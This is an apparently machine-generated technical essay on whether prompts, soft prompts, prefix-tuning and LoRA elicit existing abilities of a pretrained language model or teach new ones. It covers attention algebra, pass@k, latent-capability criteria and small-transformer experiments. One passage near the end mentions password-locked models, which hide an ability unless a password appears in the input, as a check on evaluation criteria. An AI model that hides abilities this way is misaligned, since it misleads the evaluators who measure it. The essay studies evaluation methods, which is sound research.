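# Eliciting versus teaching: can small adaptations of a pretrained language model add abilities, or only bring out existing ones?

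## Ways of adapting a pretrained model, and the question they raise

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Anyone with a copy can adapt it to a particular job, such as translating or summarising. Methods that need little computation leave nearly all of the network unchanged. They put an instruction before the input or train a small number of extra values. A widespread claim is that such adaptation only brings out abilities the model already has. Elicitation is adaptation that brings out an ability the model has but does not show by default, while teaching is adaptation that supplies task-relevant structure the model lacked. The difference matters to people who test what a model can do, because a low score may reflect a missing ability or just a poor prompt.

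### What a pretrained transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The length of that vector is the model's width. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises the vector at every position, and the model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The model's weights, which are large matrices of numbers, determine each step. During pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the text. A model that has been pretrained but not trained further is called a base model.

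Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, and the feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention runs in several heads side by side. A head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_k, \qquad v_i = x_i W_v$$

The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

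$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key. The sum stops at $i$ because, in a model that predicts the next token, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These shares are the head's attention pattern. The output of the head is the sum of the values, weighted by the shares:

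$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

The query and key matrices determine which positions a head takes information from, and the value matrix what information it takes. The layer concatenates the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the vector at position $i$.

### From a prompt to new weights

The adaptation methods differ in how deep in this computation they make changes. All the counts can be based on one version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has a width of 4,096, 32 layers and 6.7 billion weights (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*).

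A hard prompt is a sequence of ordinary tokens placed before the input. It involves no training and affects the output only because later positions attend to the prompt's positions and take values from them. A few-shot prompt is a hard prompt that contains solved examples of the task. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token window.

A soft prompt replaces the tokens with trained vectors, which need not match any word in the vocabulary. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained such vectors on labelled examples and kept all the model's weights frozen. The number of trained parameters is the number of vectors times the model's width, so a soft prompt of 20 vectors in the example model has 81,920 parameters.

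*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) goes further by placing trained vectors at every layer, where the heads use them as additional keys and values. A prefix of 20 positions needs 20 × 2 × 4,096 × 32 numbers, or about 5.2 million.

Li and Liang ranked these methods by expressive power, the range of behaviour that each can get out of the same frozen model, with hard prompts lowest, soft prompts above them and prefixes highest. Soft prompts rank above hard prompts by definition, since a hard prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors must all belong to real tokens. Prefixes rank above soft prompts in models where positions attend only backwards. In these models, the keys and values at the soft prompt's positions do not depend on the text that follows, so a prefix can store them, along with combinations that no soft prompt would produce. This argument does not fully carry over to T5, the model family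 that Lester and colleagues used. Positions in T5's encoder also attend forwards, so each layer can revise the soft prompt's representation based on the input, which a fixed prefix does not allow.

There is now a proof of a real gap at the lower step. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, showed that for some sets of questions, no transformer can reach a required loss on every possible assignment of answers when it is adapted only by hard prompts of polynomial length. This is plausible because, with enough questions, there are far more ways to assign the answers than there are prompts of limited length. Earlier results that they cite show that soft prompts do not have this limit and can make a suitable transformer memorise any finite dataset. Yu and colleagues also proved that finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard, so no known efficient method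 finds it in every case, and a failed search for a prompt is weak evidence that none exists.

The evidence for the upper step is experimental, and it depends on model size. Li and Liang tested GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million weights, on writing restaurant descriptions from tables of data. The full prefix scored 69.7 in BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference texts on a scale up to 100, while trained input vectors alone scored 62.2 at best. Li and Liang concluded that the input layer is not expressive enough. But Lester and colleagues found that on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, the gap between soft prompts and full fine-tuning shrank as models grew and disappeared at 11 billion weights. Even a single trained vector gave strong results at that size. Some of the gap in the smaller model may therefore reflect the model's limited abilities or the difficulty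 of training the vectors.

A steering vector is a fixed vector (4,096 numbers in the example model) added to the model's internal vectors at a chosen layer. Researchers can train it, or compute it as the difference between the model's average internal vectors on two contrasting sets of text. Trained vectors can carry a lot of specific content. Subramani and colleagues (2020), cited by Li and Liang, found that a pretrained network of an older type would reproduce arbitrary sentences if they optimised a separate vector for each one.

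An adapter is a small trained network inserted between the frozen parts of a layer. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, write its effect on an internal vector $h$ as

$$h \leftarrow h + f(hW_{\text{down}})W_{\text{up}}$$

The first matrix reduces $h$ to a few numbers, $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and the second matrix expands the result back to full width. With a bottleneck of 64 numbers and two adapters per layer, the example model gains about 33.6 million trained numbers, not counting small additive terms.

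LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, alters the weight matrices themselves. Hu and colleagues, who proposed it in *LoRA* (2021), froze each pretrained matrix $W$ and added the product of two thin trained matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The rank $r$ is the inner dimension of that product. At rank 1, the update computes one number from the input vector and adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by that number. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values as the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output sizes. For a square matrix in the example model, that is 8,192 values at rank 1, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. On the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues could cut the number of trained values by a factor of 10,000 and still match full fine-tuning, which retrains every weight.

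| Method | What the adapter of the model chooses or trains | Trained numbers in the example model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt, with or without examples | Tokens from the vocabulary | 0 |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | Vectors before the input | 81,920 |
| Prefix, 20 positions | Keys and values at all 32 layers | 5.2 million |
| Steering vector, one layer | A vector added to internal vectors | 4,096 |
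| Adapters, bottleneck 64 | Two small networks per layer | 33.6 million |
| LoRA, rank 1, one square matrix | Two thin matrices | 8,192 |
| LoRA, rank 8, query and value matrices at all layers | 64 pairs of thin matrices | 4.2 million |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 6.7 billion |

The methods in the table from soft prompts to LoRA are all parameter-efficient, which means they train far fewer numbers than the model has weights.

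### Context and weights

The table doesn't show whether a method is context-based or weight-based, which matters more than the counts. Hard prompts, few-shot examples, soft prompts and prefixes are context-based. They change what the model can attend to, and the pretrained weights do the rest of the computation. Adapters, LoRA and full fine-tuning are weight-based because they alter or add weights. Lester and colleagues drew the same contrast between their soft prompts, which leave the function that processes the input fixed, and adapters, which modify it. Steering vectors belong with the weight-based methods, although they don't overwrite any weights, because adding the same vector at every position has the same effect as changing a bias term in that layer.

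The division reflects a difference in how the methods can change attention, although their similar algebra could make the division look like bookkeeping. Junxian He and colleagues showed that a prefix's effect on a head has almost the same algebraic form as an adapter's, and they treat prefixes, adapters and LoRA alike as ways of adding something to the model's internal vectors. But a prefix still works through the head's frozen query matrix, and within a layer it cannot change how the head divides attention among the other positions relative to one another. A LoRA update to the query matrix can do that directly. It can also do so with fewer trained numbers, since the rank-8 LoRA in the table is smaller than the 20-position prefix.

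The claim therefore has to be judged separately for each family. In context-based methods, the frozen network does all the processing, which gives the claim some initial support. It is still unclear how varied a frozen network's behaviour can be, and how much new information a long or trained context can add. Weight-based methods give the claim no such initial support. A full-rank LoRA update can turn a matrix into any other matrix of the same shape, and full fine-tuning could in principle continue the pretraining. The claim is not plausible for unlimited weight changes, so for this family it has to be restricted to small changes, with a stated limit on their size. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, argue that prompting has some fundamental limits that only weight tuning can overcome. If they are right, showing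 that no prompt produces an ability does not settle whether a small LoRA update could.

### How the claim arose

Brown and colleagues drew wide attention to few-shot prompting in 2020. The largest GPT-3 model correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in the trivia benchmark TriviaQA when given only an instruction, and 71.2% when also given solved examples. That equalled or beat the best fine-tuned systems that also answered without looking anything up. The model's weights did not change. The paper's title calls this learning, but Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learned a task from the examples or recognised one it had seen in pretraining. They thought the answer varied by task. They wrote that translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining", but thought the model probably learned to unscramble words or use invented ones from the examples in the prompt.

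Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that few-shot examples mainly serve to locate a task among those the model has already learned. A handful of sentence pairs is too little to teach French, so a model that translates well after seeing them must have learned the vocabulary and grammar in pretraining. If so, a good prompt without examples should work as well, and they tested this on French-to-English translation with two GPT-3 models. On the larger model, the prompt format from the GPT-3 paper scored 18.7 BLEU with no examples and 27.9 with ten. A simpler format, just the names of the two languages with colons, scored 33.3 with no examples, 27.6 with one, and 33.4 with ten. When they inspected the outputs, they found that the model had treated the single example as part of a continuing story.

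The experiment is good evidence that results from the original format understated what the model could do, but it is weak support for a general claim. It covers only translation, which Brown and colleagues had already attributed to pretraining. On the smaller model, the bare layout without examples scored 23.5, below the original format's 25.1 with ten examples, though a more elaborate prompt about a masterful translator reached 26.5. Brown and colleagues had reported 38.3 for the larger model with 64 examples, a condition that Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun. They claimed only that GPT-3 is "often" not learning from its examples.

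In the same year, Li and Liang compared prefix-tuning with full fine-tuning of GPT-2 Medium on three datasets that call for describing tables in prose. The prefix had 250,000 to 500,000 parameters, about 0.1% as many as the model. Prefix-tuning scored 69.7 BLEU against 68.2 for full fine-tuning on the restaurant data, 55.1 against 46.5 on the second dataset, and 46.4 against 46.2 on the third. With only 50 to 500 training examples, it scored 2.9 BLEU higher on average. A prefix this small can hardly contain the English language, so the frozen model must have supplied most of the skill.

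The adaptation could still have taught the model something, however, because a quarter of a million numbers at 16 bits each take up half a megabyte, enough to store the conventions of a restaurant dataset and a fair amount more. The prefix also didn't match full fine-tuning on every task. When another model, BART, summarised news articles, a 0.1% prefix scored 35.05 on ROUGE-L, a similar overlap measure, against 37.25 for full fine-tuning. Enlarging the prefix to 2% closed only about half of the gap. He et al. likewise found that the parameter-efficient methods of 2021 lagged behind full fine-tuning on harder tasks with plentiful data, until they combined features of several methods into a better one. Small differences in this literature should be treated with caution anyway. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, reviewed 64 papers that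 propose such methods and found only nine that clearly documented repeated training runs for both the new method and its main rival.

The claim has since spread well beyond these experiments. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, for instance, a model gets almost all its knowledge and skill from pretraining. To make the question one that evidence can help answer, we can ask, for a given pretrained model, task, and adaptation method and size, how much of the structure that the adapted model uses to do the task was already in the pretrained weights and how much the adaptation added.

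## What it means for a capability to be already in the model

Whether an ability was already in the pretrained weights depends on what it means for a model to have an ability. *Position* (2025) argues that most benchmark tests of AI systems treat a score as a measurement of capability without defining capability. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers usually settle conflicting findings informally, for example by publishing a surprising failure or by attributing a success to peculiarities of the test questions.

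A latent capability is an ability that a model has, by some stated criterion, but does not show by default. An ability might count as present by at least four criteria: the model sometimes gives correct answers, a practical budget is enough to reach them, the right computation exists inside the network, or very little added information is needed to bring the ability out.

### Sampling

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same question can get different answers. The sampling criterion counts an ability as present if some of those answers are correct. Suppose each answer is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ answers are then wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the probability that at least one is correct, known as pass@k, is

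$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model has probability $p = 0.01$ of answering correctly on each try, it will almost always fail on a single try, but it has about a 92% chance of at least one correct answer in 256 tries. With $p = 0.0001$, the chance in 256 tries is about 2.5%, and reaching the same 92% would take about 25,700 tries.

Evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of answers. If they put the observed share of correct answers into the formula, the result is too low on average. When $p$ is 0.5, for example, the true pass@2 is 0.75, but this shortcut averages 0.625 over repeated pairs of samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an estimator that is right on average. They draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the share of all possible groups of $k$ that contain at least one correct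 answer:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that this works only if the answers are sampled independently for the same prompt and $n$ is reasonably large compared with $k$.

The number of tries allowed per problem, $k$, can change which of two systems scores higher. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical test with three problems. One system solves them with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one try per problem, the first system averages 53% and the second 13%. With 20 tries, the second averages 84% and the first only 67%, because the first almost never solves its hardest problem. Guessing also scores well when $k$ is large, since ten random guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options include the right answer 94% of the time.

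### Reachability

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the term accessible support for the set of behaviours that a model can produce in practice, given limits on sampling, search, training and how far training may move the model from its starting point. In their terms, elicitation makes behaviours in this set more probable, while creation, which roughly corresponds to teaching, changes the set.

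Their argument is about training that comes after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example answers, while reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward. People often describe the former as imitation and the latter as discovery. Li and Liu analyse both as ways of reweighting $p_0(y|x)$, the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. On their account, the ideal result of training is the distribution $q$ that minimises

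$$\mathcal{F}_x(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[E(x,y)] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

The energy $E(x,y)$ is low for answers that the training signal favours. In reinforcement learning, it is the negative of the reward. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(q/p_0)$ over answers drawn from $q$. It measures how far the new distribution has moved from the base model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The name "free energy" comes from physics, where a similar formula balances energy against entropy.

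To find the minimum, Li and Liu add a multiplier $\lambda$ that makes the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to $q(y|x)$ to zero. Rearranged, that condition is

$$\log q(y|x) = \log p_0(y|x) - \frac{E(x,y) + \lambda}{\beta} - 1$$

Taking the exponential of both sides gives

$$q^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y|x)\, \exp\left[-\frac{E(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The new probability of each answer is its old probability times a factor. For two answers $a$ and $b$ with rewards $R_a$ and $R_b$, it follows that

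$$\log\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R_a - R_b}{\beta}$$

Suppose a correct answer has a base probability of 0.0001 and a common wrong answer has 0.5, a ratio of 1 to 5,000. The first term is about −8.5. If the correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, the second term is 5 at $\beta = 0.2$, and the wrong answer is still about 34 times as likely as the correct one. At $\beta = 0.1$ the second term is 10, and the correct answer becomes about four times as likely as the wrong one. A modest change in training can therefore seem to add a new ability suddenly, even though the model could already produce the answer.

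Li and Liu describe the base model's behaviours as a landscape. Basins hold behaviours that the model produces reliably. Tails hold rare ones that show up only with many samples, and training that makes them common is still elicitation. Behaviours behind barriers require a series of unlikely steps. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 170,000 tries. But if a checker can recognise a correct step, and the model gets ten tries at each, it finishes about 75% of the time with at most 100 attempted steps. Li and Liu place such cases near the boundary of the accessible support, since the gain comes from changing how the model generates answers. A behaviour is unsupported if its base probability is zero, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

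That last category is empty in a softmax model, because softmax gives every token a positive probability. Li and Liu acknowledge this and say that strict mathematical support is "too weak" a test. But the equation works the same way for a base probability of one in ten as for one in a trillion, so only the budget can separate elicitation from creation. They do not propose a standard budget or a single way to estimate the accessible support, and they report no experiments. A verdict of "reachable" holds only for a stated model, decoding method, way of checking answers and amount of computation.

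### Mechanism

Under the mechanism criterion, an ability counts as present if the weights already implement a computation that performs it, so that a prompt or a small update only has to select that computation. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, allow for tests of a model's internal processing. Such a test could require that the model represent a certain property of the input while it processes a question, whatever it outputs.

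Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Inside-Out* that a model's internal state can contain information that sampling misses. They put about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. On separate questions, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that uses the model's internal vector for a question and a candidate answer to estimate whether the answer is correct. For 9% of the test questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced that answer in the samples. The share was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 0.01.

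One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, and BMW does make an engine called the B58. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples, although "Volvo" did. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the BMW ones.

The models also often produced correct answers that the probe did not favour. A perfect judge that picked a correct answer whenever the samples contained one would have scored 44.3% on average, while picking the probe's favourite scored 23.7%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that these answers could be guesses, though a linear probe may also miss some of what a model has stored. Their results are good evidence that sampling and internal tests can disagree, but weaker evidence that a whole skill can be hidden in this way, because the questions concerned single facts and recognising a supplied answer is easier than recalling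 it. They also note that one mislabelled candidate can change the result for a question.

### Cheapness

A model with a latent ability and a model without it can get the same score before further training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two differ in what it takes to improve that score. Bringing out an existing ability may take very little data and computation, whereas teaching a new one has to supply more information.

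A simplified case shows why one example can have a large effect. The right answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on the task. If a model can already follow 1,024 equally likely rules and an example fits only one of them, the example removes 10 bits of uncertainty about which rule to use, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, without teaching the model to add.

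Harding and Sharadin make a similar point about weights. If a model can learn a task through fine-tuning that takes very little computation compared with its original training, they count this as indirect evidence that it already had the ability. But judging whether an adaptation is small requires a unit of measurement. Donoway and colleagues measure generalizable information in bits. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score, because supporters and critics of that hypothesis had been working without a precise definition.

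### Five cases

Even in simple cases, an ability can meet one criterion and fail another. In the table below, an ability passes the sampling test if the model has at least a 50% chance of producing a correct answer in 256 tries, using whatever prompt the case includes. It is reachable if the model can produce it with modest resources and no new information about the task, although a user may split the task into steps. It passes the added-information test if fewer than 1,000 added bits are enough to enable the whole task. These thresholds are arbitrary, and other choices would change some entries.

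The cases are as follows:

- Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Here it takes an exam with 500 questions, each of which has a ten-token answer.
- A model that knows nothing about the exam's subject gets a prompt that lists all 500 answers.
- A model lacks one fact, a random ten-digit catalogue number.
- A model can translate French and add up amounts with 90% reliability each, but when someone asks for the total of a French invoice in one go, it succeeds with probability 0.0001.
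- A model has never seen a certain language, and a user puts a 300-page textbook on it into the prompt. The model then translates new sentences well.

| Case | Sampling | Reachability | Mechanism | Cheapness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-token sampler | No, unless tries are unlimited | No | No | No |
| Prompt with all the answers | Yes | No | Only for looking up answers | No |
| One missing fact | No | No | No | Yes |
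| Two known skills together | No | Yes, in two steps | For each skill, perhaps not for the link | Yes |
| Model with a textbook | Yes | No | For reading and applying rules | No |

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM produces a given ten-token answer about once in $10^{47}$ tries. It would pass a test of any ability that can be expressed in text if the number of tries were unlimited, but with any practical limit it lacks the ability by all four criteria. Ease of adaptation is not evidence that it has the ability either, because someone would have to supply each answer in full, which takes about 78,000 bits for the 500 answers at 15.6 bits per token.

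The list of answers takes up the same 78,000 bits in a prompt, and it passes the sampling test because that test does not depend on where the answers came from. Harding and Sharadin give a one-line version, in which a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but the model has copied it rather than added the numbers. Supplying the answer to one question takes very few bits, so the requirement to use few bits has to apply to the whole task, including questions that the prompt's author has not seen.

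A capability might be counted as already in the model if a small adaptation is enough to produce it. The main weakness of this test is that adding a new fact can also take very little information. A random ten-digit number takes about 33 bits to specify, fewer than most instructions, but nothing in the model distinguishes the right number from the others, so supplying it is teaching, though on a very small scale. Suppose the missing fact were instead which of 20 familiar candidates had won an election. Blind guessing would be right 5% of the time, and 60 guesses would include the winner with 95% probability. A test that looks for the right answer among many samples would therefore fail for the number but probably pass for the election, although the model would know no more about the winner than about the number.

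Sampling and reachability give different results for the French invoice because the model can do each part of the task but usually fails when asked to do it all at once. If the user asks only for the total, the model has about a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. Asking for a translation first raises the chance to about 81% on the first try, and the extra instruction takes only a dozen or so words. The result for mechanism is less clear, because each skill has its own computation but the network may have no internal route from one to the other, and the written translation takes the place of that route. Whether the model "already had" the combined ability depends on whether the budget allows an intermediate text.

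The textbook produces nearly the same row as the list of answers, but the list helps only with the questions on it, while the model with the textbook can translate sentences that the book does not contain. To do this, the model must already be able to read and apply rules. The vocabulary and grammar, however, come from outside, and even at one bit per character, a book of 600,000 characters holds 600,000 bits. Li and Liu count new information among the things that can expand what a model can reach. By this standard, the prompt has taught the model something without changing its weights, so frozen weights are not enough to show that an adaptation only elicits.

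### Whether the claim can be wrong

Critics can object that no result could falsify the claim that small adaptations only bring out existing abilities. If an adapted model succeeds at a task, defenders of the claim conclude that the ability was there all along. If it fails, they can say that the ability is there but nobody has found the right prompt.

The usual distinction between competence and performance makes this objection hard to avoid. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes competence as having a capability and performance as successfully showing it. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and who keeps this ability even in a room too badly lit for him to use it. The idea of a latent capability makes no sense without this distinction. But the distinction also lets defenders of the claim explain away any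 failure, unless they specify which conditions can stop a model from showing a capability it has.

According to Harding and Sharadin, machine learning researchers tend to assume that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. This rules out lucky runs by UNIFORM, but it still counts a model whose prompt contains all the answers. They therefore propose, roughly, that a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries", meaning that its output is best explained as directed at the task. They do not assume that a model has intentions. In their proposed test, a change to the input that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24 in a sum, should change the output, while a change that does not matter, such as writing "plus" for the plus sign, should not. A model that follows the order to output 57 fails this test because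 it still outputs 57 when the numbers change.

Researchers have used such changes to expose misleading successes. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study of the language model BERT, which did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, explained much of its success. Its scores fell on examples the researchers wrote to make those rules give the wrong answer.

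Researchers can answer the charge of unfalsifiability by fixing the criterion before the experiment. In Harding and Sharadin's procedure, an evaluator defines success, writes many questions and tries several sets of conditions. The evaluator then discards outputs that fail a preregistered test of whether the model was trying, and checks whether it reliably succeeds on the rest. A similar rule can make it possible to test the claim that small adaptations only bring out existing abilities. Defenders of the claim could predict that the base model will solve at least half of a set of unseen problems, given 256 samples and a prompt of their choice that has up to 500 tokens and contains no answers. If the base model fails and a small update then lets it solve them, the claim is false for that model, task and budget. Researchers can also check a criterion on models in which they have hidden abilities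 themselves, such as password-locked models, which show an ability only when the input contains a password.

The reply works only for claims with stated limits. A negative result covers only the conditions tested, and the hardness proof by Yu and colleagues implies that a better prompt may still exist. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test of trying has gaps too. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to test. If a model tries on only a few of the questions, its success on those is weak evidence. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* suggests stating the inputs on which a model reliably matches the desired function, which also allows an ability to be partly present.

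### A difference of degree

Fixed thresholds make the claim testable, but they do not show that a natural boundary exists there. A success probability can take any value between zero and one, and an adaptation can add any number of bits. Harding and Sharadin argue that fine-tuning and training a new model from existing weights differ only in degree. A single adaptation can also both elicit and teach. For example, a set of worked examples can show a model which answer format to use and also supply facts it lacked. Elicitation and teaching may therefore be the ends of a scale, with most adaptations somewhere between them.

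The size of the adaptation alone cannot be that scale, because adding the missing catalogue number takes only a small adaptation and would fall at the elicitation end. A better measure would compare the information added with the range of new questions the model can then answer. Adding a 33-bit catalogue number lets the model answer one question, and the answer is itself 33 bits long. An instruction to translate into French can be about as short, but with it a suitable model can correctly translate any number of new sentences. Nearly all the information in those translations must come from the weights and the sentences, because the instruction is too small to hold it.

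## Why a prefix cannot redirect attention within a layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, argued that context-based adaptation is limited because it relies on a frozen network. They analysed prefixes, which are the most expressive context-based method in models where positions attend only backwards. Hard and soft prompts placed before the input therefore cannot do anything that a prefix cannot. They concluded that a prefix can bring out or combine skills from pretraining, but cannot teach a model a completely new task.

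Their argument rests on four claims:

- Within one layer, a prefix cannot change how a head divides its attention among the positions of the text relative to one another.
- A prefix can therefore change the head's output only by scaling it down and adding a mixture of the prefix's value vectors.
- A completely new task requires a new division of attention.
- Similar limits hold for a network with many layers.

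Algebra is enough to prove the claims about a single layer. The claims about new tasks and deep networks need experiments.

### What a prefix does to one head

Petrov and colleagues call the input text, together with any answer the model has produced so far, the content. Suppose a prefix adds $m$ positions in front of it, with keys $\tilde k_1, \dots, \tilde k_m$ and values $\tilde v_1, \dots, \tilde v_m$. For a query at content position $i$, define two sums:

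$$Z_i = \sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k}), \qquad P_i = \sum_{p=1}^{m} \exp(q_i \cdot \tilde k_p / \sqrt{d_k})$$

$Z_i$ is the denominator of the softmax without the prefix, and $P_i$ is the amount that the prefix adds to it. The query and key matrices stay frozen. If the vectors that enter the layer at the content positions also stay the same, including their position information, then so do the content's queries and keys. The new share of content position $j$ is

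$$a'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{Z_i + P_i} = a_{ij}\,\frac{Z_i}{Z_i + P_i} = (1 - \lambda_i)\,a_{ij}, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{P_i}{Z_i + P_i}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the total share of attention that goes to the prefix. Every content share shrinks by the same factor, so the factor cancels in the ratio of any two of them:

$$\frac{a'_{ij}}{a'_{il}} = \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{il}}$$

Suppose a head's exponentiated scores for three content positions are 5, 3 and 2, so their attention shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a prefix adds 6.67 to the denominator, its share is 6.67/16.67, or 0.4. The content shares fall to 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12, and the first position still gets 2.5 times as much attention as the third. If the prefix's share is 0.99 instead, the content shares are 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002, in the same ratios. A longer prefix adds more terms to $P_i$, but the content shares still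 all shrink by the same factor.

That factor can differ between queries and between heads. A prefix can take most of the attention at one position and hardly any at another, depending on how well each query matches the prefix's keys.

Petrov and colleagues analyse a version in which each layer has one trained vector per prefix position, and the frozen matrices compute a key and a value from that vector. The derivation also holds when training sets the keys and values directly. Petrov and colleagues checked the result on LLaMA, a language model from Meta, using one head of the first layer, a one-vector prefix and a single test sequence. After they rescaled the content shares to add up to one, the shares matched those of the model without a prefix. The algebra guarantees this match, so the check mainly confirms that a real model meets the derivation's assumptions.

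The output of the head follows from the new shares. If $\tilde a_{ip}$ is the share that goes to prefix position $p$, then

$$o'_i = \sum_{j \le i} a'_{ij} v_j + \sum_{p=1}^{m} \tilde a_{ip} \tilde v_p = (1 - \lambda_i)\,o_i + \sum_{p=1}^{m} \tilde a_{ip} \tilde v_p$$

The head produces its old output, scaled down, plus a bias made from the prefix's values. He et al. had derived the same formula in 2021 but did not use it to study what prefixes cannot do. The bias can be large. If the values in the example are the single numbers 2, 4 and 1, the old output is 2.4. A prefix with a value of 10 that receives 0.4 of the attention raises the output to 0.6 × 2.4 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.44.

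A one-vector prefix adds a bias that always points in the same direction, and the input affects only its strength. With several vectors, the direction can vary with the query, but only within the space that the prefix's value vectors span. He et al. pointed out that this space can cover a head's entire output space if the prefix has at least as many vectors as the output has dimensions.

Trained prefixes seem to use little of this freedom. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix to make GPT-2 label emotions in text, then measured how the last input token's attention to the prefix was split among the ten vectors. In the first layer the split was almost constant across inputs, so the vectors acted like one fixed bias. The split varied more in the third layer, where the shares of three prefix positions changed substantially. They suggest that the variation is limited because each trained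 vector must both attract attention through the key matrix and set the bias through the value matrix, and these two functions compete. This explanation applies only when the key and value come from the same vector.

### What fine-tuning can change in the same head

The score of a pair of positions depends on the weights only through the product of the query and key matrices:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i W_q W_k^\top x_j^\top = x_i H x_j^\top, \qquad H = W_q W_k^\top$$

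Full fine-tuning can replace $H$ with $H + \Delta H$, which adds $x_i\, \Delta H\, x_j^\top$ to the score. This term depends on the content of both positions, so it can raise one content score and lower another. In the example, lowering the first scaled score by 0.92 and raising the third by the same amount changes the shares from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which a prefix of any length in that layer cannot do.

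The comparison covers only prompts that come before the text, but many users paste in a document and write their instruction underneath. Beyond the first layer, the internal vectors of such an instruction depend on the document, whereas the argument requires fixed vectors. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether prompts at the end of the text are more expressive than prompts at the start.

### Tests on small transformers

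To test the claim about new tasks, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew which tasks each model had seen. They trained a model with one layer and one head to sort ten digits between 0 and 7 in ascending order, and it got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning on descending order brought its accuracy to 85% on descending order and 0% on ascending order. When they instead trained a one-vector prefix for descending order, the model scored 0% across ten runs.

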